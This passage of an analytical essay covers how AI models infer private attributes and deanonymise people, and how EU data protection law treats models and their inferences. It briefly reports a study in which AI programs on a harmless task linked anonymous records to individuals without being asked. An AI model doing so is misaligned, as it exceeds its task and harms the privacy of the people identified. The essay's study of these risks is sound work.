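The removal still helped some patients. Another of the image models had wrongly declared sick patients under 40 healthy more often than those in the largest age group, and the removal cut this gap from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4. But the removal did not hide who had been in the training data. In 72 comparisons on one collection, how clearly a model encoded a patient's sex, race or age had practically no relation to how easily one could detect that patient's records, so solving one of these problems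 does not necessarily solve the other.

### Attributes inferred from ordinary text

The models in these experiments needed further training before they revealed anything new, but Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that anyone could infer a writer's personal attributes by giving the writing to a general-purpose language model. In their best-known example, a person complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

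For the main test, the researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit, written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the comments and recorded what they could about eight attributes, including age, sex, income, occupation and location. They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. The researchers estimated that using a model cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers.

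Removing the obvious clues only partly protected privacy. The team ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which deleted names, places, dates and ages. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because regional expressions and other small hints remained.

The 85.5% accuracy measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader in cases where the reader could reach an answer, so it does not mean that GPT-4 could work out 85.5% of anyone's attributes. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal such information. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, but the researchers could assign only 1,184, of which they used the 1,066 they were fairly sure of. These labels were the researchers' own conclusions, which the users had not confirmed.

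Systems built on newer models go further because they can search the web. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with little more than a person's name and affiliation and assembles a profile from public sources. Each profile took less than ten minutes and cost less than three dollars, and over 90% of the facts reported were accurate. The program found some of these facts directly and inferred others by combining sources.

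Trained models also no longer always need names to identify people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a well-known set of supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings. When given the least information, the models identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) argues that pseudonymous accounts were safe mainly because unmasking them took too much work, and that this protection is now gone.

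Models can combine inference with what they retain from training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. It recognised the reviewers because it had trained on their other writing.

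Song and Shmatikov's models could choose only among the 151 or 137 authors in their datasets, whereas this model could have named anyone. The result depends heavily on how much a person has published. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author of 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. A frequent commenter who deletes every post today will remain recognisable to models already trained on those posts. Someone who has written little online is less likely to be identified this way.

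### A fact missing from every document

A developer worried about a particular fact may try to delete it from the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer such a fact from scattered hints. They gave five real cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, made-up names such as "City 50337". They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another known place at least 2,000 kilometres away.

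No statement gave the city's real name, and no single distance was enough to work it out. When the team later asked for the name, the model gave the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city, such as what people there commonly eat. It did this without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

Four other tasks gave similar but less consistent results. Models trained only on the outcomes of single coin tosses, for example, showed signs of having learned how biased a coin was. Models often failed on more complicated patterns, though GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) continues this research with models that combine facts from earlier training documents with examples they see later.

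The finding suggests that a model might still infer a person's diagnosis from mentions of prescriptions, clinic visits and sick leave, even if every sentence stating the diagnosis were deleted from the training data. But the experiments concerned cities, coins and mathematical functions, not people. The team also prepared thousands of clean, consistent hints for each fact, and few private individuals leave such a record. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer much more complex hidden facts.

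### When most positive results are wrong

Even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose the depression detector flags 80% of people who are depressed (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of people who are not (its specificity). If an employer used it on 1,000 applicants, of whom 10% were depressed, it would correctly flag about 80 people and wrongly flag about 180.

Of the 100 depressed applicants, the detector flags 80. Of the 900 others, it wrongly flags 20%, which is 180. It has then flagged 260 people, and the share who are really depressed is

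$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

So the detector is right about roughly 31% of the people it flags.

The same detector might have looked much better in the hospital. If half the people in the original study were depressed, the same calculation gives 80%. The model is unchanged, but the employer is using it on a group in which depression is rarer, so a larger share of its alarms are false. A test result from one setting can therefore be a poor guide to how reliable a model will be in another.

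The 180 applicants are rejected like the 80, because the employer acts on the score whether or not the applicant is ill. The employer is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have worked. Of the 740 it did not reject, only 20 (2.7%) are depressed, so the detector will seem to work. If several employers buy the same model, a healthy person who naturally speaks slowly and in a flat tone may be rejected by all of them.

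Language models can draw unfounded conclusions about people even when the task is not a medical assessment. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 partly invented people and set them six tasks, including writing a dating profile and a letter of recommendation. Another model then judged whether 143,616 claims in the results had support, and it agreed with a human checker on 95% of a sample. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims had no adequate basis in the three facts.

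The judge counted lucky guesses as unsupported, so an unsupported claim is not always false. Three facts are also very little to write a letter from. But a reader cannot easily tell which statements in the letter rest on evidence. In a small additional test with two invented people, most models kept adding inferred attributes to a stored profile, and those that added fastest rarely removed any. If real assistants behave the same way, a wrong guess from one conversation could influence answers long afterwards.

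### Evidence from systems in use

In most of these experiments, the researchers were trying to extract the information. Song and Shmatikov trained a second model to do it, Gichoya and colleagues supplied labels for race, and Staab and colleagues asked directly for age and income. Their results show what a motivated person can do with a model, but not how many employers or insurers have done it, or how often a hidden attribute affects a model's answers in ordinary use.

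Ko and colleagues found that programs carrying out a harmless task sometimes linked anonymous records to individuals without being asked, although they did so more often when told to. The test was controlled, so the result is a reason to look for the same behaviour in commercial systems, but it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is there.

Companies infer some things about their users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) treats inference as central to how chatbots personalise their answers. Chen and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of ten large social platforms with built-in language models and found that half say explicitly that they use people's posts for inference by those models. Because a policy covers only what a company allows itself to do, the review doesn't establish what these companies conclude about anyone, or whether those conclusions reach someone who decides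 about jobs, credit or insurance.

To measure that, researchers would need information that companies seldom publish, such as which models they bought, what they entered into them and which decisions followed. Even this information would not cover cases like Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's hepatitis example.

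## Whether models and their inferences count as personal data

If an authority suspected that a hiring system contained a hidden hepatitis estimate, it could demand the company's records only where data protection law applied to some part of what the system does. Purpose limitation likewise restricts only the use of personal data, which must relate to an identifiable person. Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model meets that test, since it consists of numbers that nobody wrote down about anyone in particular. The applicant's score of 0.70 plainly relates to a person, but it is an estimate, and the law may treat estimates differently from recorded facts.

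### Models that reveal their training data

In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued that some models are personal data. They noticed the gap between training and use that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier later tried to close. The gap was growing in importance as companies increasingly traded models instead of data, which data protection law makes hard to trade freely.

Their argument depends on two kinds of attack. Suppose the hospital trains its model on table $B$, which contains its patients' voices and diagnoses. An employer obtains the model and holds table $A$, with details of its staff, a few of whom were patients at the hospital. In a model inversion attack, the employer uses the model and $A$ to estimate what $B$ contains about those few people. In a membership inference attack, it learns only which of its staff appear in $B$. Some attacks require access to the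 model's parameters, while others require only the ability to query it.

An inversion can be approximate. It differs from ordinary prediction because it is more accurate for people in the training data than for people outside it. If a depression model guesses the diagnosis correctly for 80% of people outside the training data and 97% of the patients it was trained on, a general pattern explains the 80%, and the other 17 percentage points come from something the model has retained about those patients.

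Veale and colleagues cited researchers who had used a model for dosing an anticoagulant, together with some demographic details, to recover genetic markers of patients in its training data. Others they cited had reconstructed faces from a face recognition system well enough that skilled online workers could pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Support vector machines, a type of model, store some of their training examples outright because they need them to make predictions.

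The legal argument compares models to pseudonymised data, which remain personal data under the GDPR because someone with the key can reverse the codes. A model vulnerable to inversion resembles the coded records, and table $A$ resembles the key. The analogy is strongest when one organisation holds both. For cases where different organisations hold them, Veale and colleagues relied on *Breyer* (C-582/14), in which the Court of Justice (CJEU) held in 2016 that one party need not hold all the information needed to identify someone. They thought membership inference could also make a model personal data, since the CJEU reads "any information" about a person very broadly.

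If an invertible model counts as personal data, the hospital could sell it only for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected its patients' data. The buyer would also have to tell the patients where the model came from or, if it couldn't contact them, perhaps publish this on its website. Outsiders could then trace how models move between companies. Other data protection rights would be harder to apply to models. Querying a model is more like consulting the whole training dataset than looking up one record, so a single patient's objection might stop everyone from using it.

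Veale and colleagues had doubts about their own proposal. They knew of no such attack outside research, and they called it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw. For example, a hospital that trained its model for too long, as Askari and Golnari did in one of their X-ray experiments, would be more likely to face a purpose limit than one that stopped early, even though both models could be equally useful to an employer.

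### The Hamburg authority's argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that large language models store no personal data and that merely keeping one on a server is therefore not processing under the GDPR.

A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which the model handles as numbers. Training adjusts how likely each piece is to follow others in a given context. In the authority's view, the fact that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, "effort") is a fact about German, not about Mia Müller. When the model generates a sentence about her, it builds a new one from such probabilities and does not retrieve a stored one.

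The authority then compared tokens with the kinds of information that the CJEU had treated as personal data, including internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike these, tokens and the relationships between them don't point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. On this view, they therefore don't "relate" to anyone, so it doesn't matter whether anyone might be identifiable.

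Researchers have nevertheless extracted passages of training text from language models. The authority replied that a model can produce a matching passage by chance, and that confirming a real extraction requires access to the training data, which developers rarely publish. It also relied on the CJEU's rule that a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. An attack takes skill and time and might break German criminal law. One research team reported spending only about $200, but the authority objected that this covered 25 million queries, not the experts' work or the comparison of the results with nine terabytes of text.

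The argument from tokens would also imply that a word-processed document about Mia Müller is not personal data, since it is stored as numbers, none of which is about her on its own. The document is still personal data. The test is whether someone can recover a statement about her from the numbers taken together. The authority answers a related comparison, with encryption, by saying that no key restores the complete training data. This is true, but a model that outputs one patient's diagnosis has revealed personal data even if the rest of the training data cannot be recovered.

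The argument from effort is stronger because it applies the CJEU's own test. But its conclusion can change whenever someone develops an attack that takes less effort. An attacker also doesn't always need the training data to confirm a result, since anyone who extracts a telephone number can check it by dialing.

The paper's argument would change less in practice than its main claim suggests. People could still demand access to what a chatbot receives and produces about them, and have it corrected or erased. Developers would still have to comply with the GDPR when they train a model on personal data. But the GDPR would not apply to the model itself, so purpose limitation would not restrict its sale.

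Other authorities were divided. The Hamburg DPA cites a similar view from its Danish counterpart, which compared a model to a statistical report containing only conclusions and aggregated figures. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the authority of Baden-Württemberg, another German state, accepted that someone may be identifiable from data coded as numbers. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a position in between, treating the prompt as the means of identifying a person. Whether a model contains personal data then depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt in a given application. The same model might contain personal data when it runs a public chatbot but not when it only sorts invoices.

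### The EDPB's test for anonymity

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted five months after the Hamburg paper, gives no general answer. The EDPB holds that a model can never be anonymous if it is designed to supply information about the people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. Authorities must assess all other models case by case. The EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the data no longer resemble the original records. It adds that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg paper's argument about tokens.

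A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time, available technology, other information people may have and how unusual the training records are. It also covers people who were never supposed to have access to the model. A model on the open internet therefore needs tougher testing than one that only a hospital's employees can use.

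The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. A model could fail the test because of a few patients with unusual records, even if the likelihood is insignificant for everyone else. The EDPB doesn't say what probability counts as insignificant, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

The developer has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. An authority would look at how the developer chose and filtered the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documents don't show that the developer took effective measures, the authority may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Under Hamburg's position,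 by contrast, nobody needs to test a language model to show that it is outside the GDPR.

One of the EDPB's formulations requires that no output "relate to" the people whose data trained the model, which causes difficulty when the model is later used on one of those people. Suppose a patient whose data trained the depression model applies for a job, and the employer runs the model on a recording of the interview. The score relates to someone in the training data, so on a literal reading the model isn't anonymous. But the score comes from the new recording and a general pattern, and would be about the same if the patient had never joined the study. A better test is whether the output reveals more about the patient than it would about a similar person whose data wasn't used in training, which is also how Veale and colleagues distinguish inversion from prediction.

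The EDPB observes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about people outside the training data, but its test for anonymity does not protect those people. If the hospital's model reveals nothing about the patients in its training data, it counts as anonymous under the test, even if it reveals a great deal about job applicants.

### Identification depends on who holds the data

The EDPB's test covers what the developer "or another person" could find out. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (C-413/23 P, 2025), usually called *SRB*, the CJEU considered whose ability to identify people matters. The case did not involve machine learning.

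The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, forced the sale of Banco Popular in 2017. It then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each marked with a random code that only the Board could link to a name. Five people complained that the Board's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Board had broken its duty to inform them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision, and the Supervisor appealed.

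The CJEU rejected the Supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data are personal data for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which had the key, but might not have been personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could not undo the coding or identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking. The CJEU reasoned that if the existence of a key settled the question, the legal test of which means of identification people are reasonably likely to use would be pointless.

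Two limits keep organisations from easily using this to avoid data protection law. If a recipient passes coded data on to someone who can reasonably identify the people, the data are personal for both that transfer and the later processing. The second limit, which led the CJEU to set aside the General Court's judgment, concerns the duty to inform. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), that duty applies when an organisation collects the data and must be judged from that organisation's point of view. The Board therefore had to tell people about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

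Strictly, the judgment interprets the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the CJEU reads those rules in the same way as the GDPR. (The Council's version of the Digital Omnibus leaves the GDPR's definition of personal data as it is.)

Under *SRB*, the same model file could be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Suppose someone could extract information about patients from the depression model, but only if they already had detailed recordings of those patients. The hospital has these recordings, so the model is probably personal data for the hospital, which would have to apply the compatibility test before selling it. For an employer with no such recordings and no reasonable way to get them, the model might be anonymous. Purpose limitation would then restrict the hospital's sale of the model but not the employer's use of it, at least until the employer passed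 it to someone who could identify the patients.

*SRB* gives less guidance on whether parameters relate to anyone. The CJEU held that personal opinions are necessarily linked to the people who express them, so the Supervisor had not needed to examine the comments' purpose or effect. Nobody expresses an opinion through a model's parameters, so a court would have to decide whether the parameters relate to the patients by their content, purpose or effect. Hamburg and Veale and colleagues reach different results on these criteria.

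### Legal analysis and exam answers

The CJEU developed these criteria in cases about documents that assess someone. In *YS and Others* (C-141/12), decided in 2014, three applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see an official's internal note on their cases. Panopticon's *Legal analysis of individual's situation is not their personal data* (2013), a barristers' blog post on the Advocate General's opinion, reports that the authorities gave them some of the contents but withheld the legal analysis.

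The CJEU agreed with the authorities that the analysis was not itself personal data, because it was information about how an authority had assessed and applied the law. The facts in the note, such as an applicant's nationality, were personal data, even where the analysis repeated them. EU Law Analysis (2014) explains that the CJEU linked this to the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check whether data about them are correct. Extending the right to legal reasoning would have turned it into a general right to see administrative documents. A full and intelligible summary of the personal data was enough to satisfy the right.

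The CJEU went further in the other direction in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (C-434/16, 2017). Nowak had failed an accountancy exam in Ireland in 2009 and asked the examining body for all the data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection authority supported that decision.

The CJEU held that both the answers and the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data. "Any information" includes opinions and assessments as well as objective facts. The answers reflected what he knew and how he reasoned, the examining body had collected them to judge his ability, and the result could affect his chances of entering the profession. The comments were also the examiner's personal data, since they expressed the examiner's opinion. Neither *YS* nor *Nowak* involved machine learning.

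The two rulings are hard to reconcile fully, because an examiner applies a standard to a person's work much as an immigration official applies the law to a person's circumstances. One can distinguish the rulings by the main subject of the text. The examiner's comments described Nowak's performance, while the legal analysis explained what the law required given facts the applicants could check separately.

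On this distinction, the depression score is much closer to *Nowak*. It is an assessment of the applicant, the employer calculates it to judge them, and they may be rejected because of it. The employer's rule of rejecting anyone above 0.6 and the model's parameters are closer to the law in *YS*, because they are the same for everyone. An applicant could therefore ask for the 0.70 as personal data, but could not ask for the formula on this ground alone. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions, as the CJEU interpreted them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, fill part of that gap by requiring an explanation.

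Even where an assessment is personal data, the person's rights over it may be limited. The CJEU said in *Nowak* that a candidate cannot use the right to correct data to change wrong answers after an exam, because the answers accurately record what the candidate knew that day. An employer could similarly argue that a score of 0.70 accurately records what the model calculated, even if the applicant has never been depressed. That argument is weak if the employer treats the score as a statement about the applicant's health, because the accuracy of data depends on their purpose. But the applicant would have to win that dispute before getting the score corrected.

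### Ordinary data that reveal sensitive facts

If the score is also health data, the employer needs a justification under Article 9. In three judgments between 2022 and 2024, the CJEU interpreted special-category data to include information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

*OT* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The director of one such body objected. The declaration did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but readers could usually work it out from the two names. The CJEU therefore held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data. It reasoned that Article 9 covers data "revealing" certain facts, and that excluding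 facts people can deduce would defeat the article's purpose of stronger protection.

*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, concerned Meta's collection of data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, which it linked to their accounts. Germany's competition authority had prohibited the practice without users' consent. Some of the websites concerned matters such as health, party politics or gay dating. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if the processing allows information about such matters to be revealed about anyone, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

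The CJEU also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under Article 9. The EDPB quotes this passage in its opinion on AI models, and it could affect developers who copy large parts of the web. In that case, Facebook used the data for automated profiling and personalised advertising, but the CJEU did not decide the status of a trained model or its predictions.

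In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, a German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines that need no prescription through Amazon, and a competing pharmacist complained that customers had not validly consented to the use of their health data. The CJEU held that a customer's name, address and order details are health data, because they link a person to a medicine and its uses. The customer might be buying for someone else, but the CJEU thought a certain degree of probability was enough. Again, the case did not involve machine learning, since anyone who reads an order for hay fever tablets can guess why someone placed it.

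These rulings strongly suggest that the depression score is health data. Under *Lindenapotheke*, the inference need not be certain, so it does not matter that the score is only a probability. Nor does it have to be correct under *Meta Platforms*, so Article 9 would also protect the 180 healthy people whom the detector wrongly flagged in the earlier example.

It is much less clear when the protection begins. In *OT*, the names were special-category data even if no reader had yet inferred anything sensitive from them. By the same reasoning, every interview recording might become health data as soon as someone built a model that could detect depression in it. Models can infer race from vital signs and income from casual comments, so almost all personal data would eventually fall under Article 9. Companies would then need explicit consent or another special justification for even the simplest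 tasks, and the distinction between ordinary and sensitive data would no longer serve a purpose.

One possible limit is to count only sensitive facts that are apparent to an ordinary reader of the data, as they were in *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*. Another comes from recital 51 of the GDPR, under which a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified. A court could treat voices similarly, so that an interview recording became health data when the employer started analysing it for signs of illness. That would cover the hiring tool but not every voicemail. However, recital 51 concerns identification, not illness, and none of the three judgments adopts this limit.

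### New knowledge from old police data

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt more directly with drawing new conclusions from existing data in *Automated data analysis* (2023). The case concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police use software to link separate databases and search them for connections. Hesse had bought its software from the American company Palantir in 2017 and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these were precautionary, meaning that the police were trying to prevent serious crimes before a specific danger had arisen. Hamburg had not yet used its power.

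Under the court's case law, police may continue to use data within the original purpose if the same authority uses them for the same task and to protect the same interests. They may generally use data for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive methods. The legislature must authorise the change of purpose, and police may use data from serious intrusions only for comparably serious aims.

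The court held that these rules may not be enough for automated analysis. It pointed out that purpose limitation dates from a time when officers mostly reviewed and linked data themselves, so their capacity for work limited what they could learn. Software removes that limit. It can combine details that reveal little separately into profiles of people's movements, behaviour and relationships, and can add assumptions based on correlations alone. These conclusions may be more intrusive than the collection of any of the data. The court therefore treated the production of new knowledge as a separate interference with informational self-determination, which needs a justification in addition to the one for changing the purpose.

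Suppose the police hold a burglary victim's address, a witness's telephone number and the registration of a car parked nearby. They might be entitled to use each item to investigate further burglaries. If software combines these items with thousands of others and flags the witness as a possible gang member, the witness faces a consequence that did not exist when the police recorded the number. Checking whether each item was used within its purpose would not reveal that consequence.

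The more kinds of data the law lets the software use, and the more open the searches it allows, the more serious the interference and the stronger the justification must be. If the analysis reveals no more than officers could realistically have found out by slower means, complying with purpose limitation may be enough. For powers as broad as those in Hesse and Hamburg, the court required at least an identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as someone's life. The precautionary powers did not meet this standard. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, under tight conditions, until September 2023 at the latest.

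The court was particularly concerned that self-learning software might refine police profiles or create new ones, and use them to judge how dangerous a person is. Such results can be discriminatory, and they can be hard to verify because the system's reasoning departs from what its programmers wrote. If the software comes from a private company or another country, there is also a risk of undetected manipulation or access by outsiders. The court allows the police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards that make up for the difficulty of checking them.

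According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, Hesse was not using AI. The court considered AI because the laws' wording permitted its use. The court explained in its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), that it must judge what a law allows, even if the necessary technology does not yet exist.

The judgment binds public authorities under German law. It does not apply to a private employer, a hospital's sale of a model or the interpretation of the GDPR, although its reasoning could influence all three. The court also did not decide whether Hesse and Hamburg had complied with purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued that point adequately. The civil rights organisation GFF, which supported the case, reports that two further complaints on the subject are pending before the court, against laws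 in Bavaria and Hesse.

### Capacity, inference and record

These authorities deal with different stages of an inference. A model may be able to infer something without having done so, it may generate an inference about an identifiable person, and someone may store the result. The depression model involves all three stages.

| State | Example | Likely status under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Latent capacity | The model is on the employer's server and nobody has run it | Not personal data about applicants; personal data about patients only if it fails the anonymity test |
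| Generated inference | The software calculates 0.70 for an applicant | Processing of the applicant's personal data, very probably including health data |
| Stored result | The employer saves the 0.70 in the applicant's file | Personal data that the applicant can ask to see and that the employer may not reuse for an incompatible purpose |

The case law applies most clearly to stored results, because Nowak's script and the Dutch officials' notes were documents that someone could retrieve and read. A saved score is also tied to the purpose it was calculated for, so an employer that calculated one for hiring would have to apply the compatibility test before giving it to an insurer.

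The GDPR covers a generated inference even if the employer deletes it at once, because the regulation's definition of processing doesn't require storage. The CJEU's approach to credit scores in *SCHUFA* supports this. But the right of access is of little use once the inference has been deleted.

EU data protection law offers the least protection against a model's latent capacity to reveal personal information. The EDPB's test and *SRB* could bring a model within the GDPR to protect the patients, but neither protects applicants before the employer runs it. The German judgment comes closest to doing so, because the court examined what the police could legally learn and set limits before they learned it. The court could do this because the police need a statute before they can analyse anyone's data, and a statute can be challenged, whereas an employer needs no comparable permission to own a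 model.

The line between a capacity and a generated inference is also less clear in software than in the table. Song and Shmatikov's gender model never displayed a person's race, but race could often be inferred from its internal numbers. The owner of such a model may not want to know anyone's race, but *Meta Platforms* suggests that the owner's intention is irrelevant if the processing allows the information to be revealed. On that reading, almost any system that analyses faces processes data about race. If the law instead counted an inference only when the system displayed or recorded it, a company could let illness or race influence a decision and avoid Article 9 as long as its system never labelled the attribute.

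## Whether a purpose limit can be stated, checked and enforced

Purpose limitation relies heavily on the companies it restricts. A developer states its own purpose for using personal data and holds most of the evidence about whether it kept to that purpose. By the time an authority acts, thousands of people may have copies of the model.

### Describing the purpose of a general-purpose model

Stating a purpose is harder for the developer of a large language model, who cannot name every task the model will perform, than for a hospital that trains a depression detector. Neither the French nor the British data protection authority accepts "training AI" as a sufficient description, but they ask for different things instead.

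The CNIL requires a developer's stated purpose to name the type of system, such as a large language model, and list its reasonably foreseeable functions and capabilities. "Development of a generative AI model" fails because it lists no capabilities, and "Development of a model to identify a person's age" fails because it leaves out the type of system. The CNIL would accept a description of a large language model that can answer questions, write emails and code, translate, summarise and classify text, and analyse feelings. As good practice, it also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions that the design rules out, and the conditions of use. A checklist from the CNIL (2026) repeats the two required parts.

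The ICO wants a description of the purpose that is understandable to the developer, the people in the training data, the people whose data the finished system will process, and the regulator. It expects a developer that writes only "developing a generative AI model" to have trouble explaining why it needs particular data. But the ICO offers no formula for a sufficiently specific purpose. Developers, campaigners and creative businesses all asked for examples, and in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) the ICO promised only to consider the request for later guidance. Some financial firms worried that if developers fix the purposes during training, the firms that use the models may have less freedom to choose what to do with them.

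The French formula is easier to follow but restricts very little, because a list of a model's capabilities doesn't state what anybody wants to do with it. "Analysing feelings" covers both a newspaper sorting its readers' letters and an employer screening applicants. The CNIL would accept a voice model "capable of identifying a speaker, his or her language, age, gender", without requiring the developer to say who will use it or why. The CNIL partly makes up for this by telling developers to consider the risks of reasonably possible uses and to remind users that they must define their own purposes.

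"Training AI" is a doubtful purpose because it would forbid almost nothing a company might do with machine learning. As Funta and Kohlenz argue, it names a technique rather than an aim. The CNIL's longer description would stop a developer that announced a language model from using the same data to build a face recognition system. Under current guidance, training a particular kind of model can therefore be a purpose, but it does little to limit what happens to the model afterwards.

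### The Cologne ruling on Meta's training

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, and on their conversations with its AI features. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction covering only the public content. It argued that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests and would be using special-category data unlawfully. It also argued that combining data from both platforms in one dataset would break the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms.

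The court rejected the application on 23 May 2025 after the summary review usual in urgent proceedings. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case, published the judgment. Meta had described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help plan holidays, draft texts and create images, all adapted to regional habits. The judges found this description of Meta's interest precise enough, and saw no equally effective way to pursue it that was less intrusive for users.

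They did not carry out a compatibility test. They held that Article 6(4) does not itself permit any processing, which supports the view that training needs its own lawful basis. They mentioned purpose limitation only as one of several duties that the consumer organisation had not focused on in its challenge, and added that companies can often still meet such duties once the AI is in operation.

This omission matters because the court held that users could expect training only for content they posted from 26 June 2024, the date for which Meta had first announced it. For older posts, training went far beyond the general product improvements that users might have foreseen. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had told the court that improving an existing service differs fundamentally from developing an independent model that anyone can use. These points would count strongly against Meta under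 the compatibility test, but when balancing interests, the judges thought it was enough that users could object or make their posts private. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether training on a photograph from 2012 is compatible with the purpose for which Meta collected it.

The judges also did not weigh later harms, such as disinformation produced by the finished AI, because they considered them too uncertain and thought people could bring separate claims about them. That is reasonable in a case about training, but it postpones scrutiny of uses until after the model exists.

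The judges accepted that the dataset would certainly contain special-category data, including facts about people who appear in other users' posts. They held that the ban in Article 9 would apply to those people's data only after they asked Meta to remove it, as the Court of Justice had held for search engines. The ICO warns developers against relying on this comparison because a search engine points to existing information and can remove a result, whereas a generative model produces new content and developers' current practices make removal difficult. The Cologne judges left open the possibility of a reference to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

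Lawyers disagree about the ruling. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found it convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025), another firm, sees it as important guidance for every company that wants to train on customer data. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, objects that the court overlooked the fact that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model that others could use even for hiring decisions. The judgment never names Llama, but the judges did record the Hamburg commissioner's point that anyone could use the model, so they were at least partly aware of this. Pesch's criticism of the evidence is stronger. The court relied on informal statements by a Meta manager and gave weight to a one-page press release that the Irish authority had issued the night before the hearing.

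The later cases have not settled the matter. The Hamburg commissioner announced an urgent procedure against Meta at the hearing, but dropped it after the judgment to support a consistent European position. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, then applied to a court in Schleswig, which dismissed the application in August 2025 because SOMI had waited too long. According to MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025), SOMI still maintained that the training was unlawful. The Cologne decision is final as an interim ruling, but heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still bring a main action. The consumer organisation told Computer Weekly that it was considering this.

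### Checking what companies do with conversations

Anyone can read a public post and ask whether its author expected Meta to train on it. A chatbot conversation is harder to check, because only the user and the company see it. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages to get an answer. An outsider who wants to know what else the company does with those conversations has to start with the company's own description.

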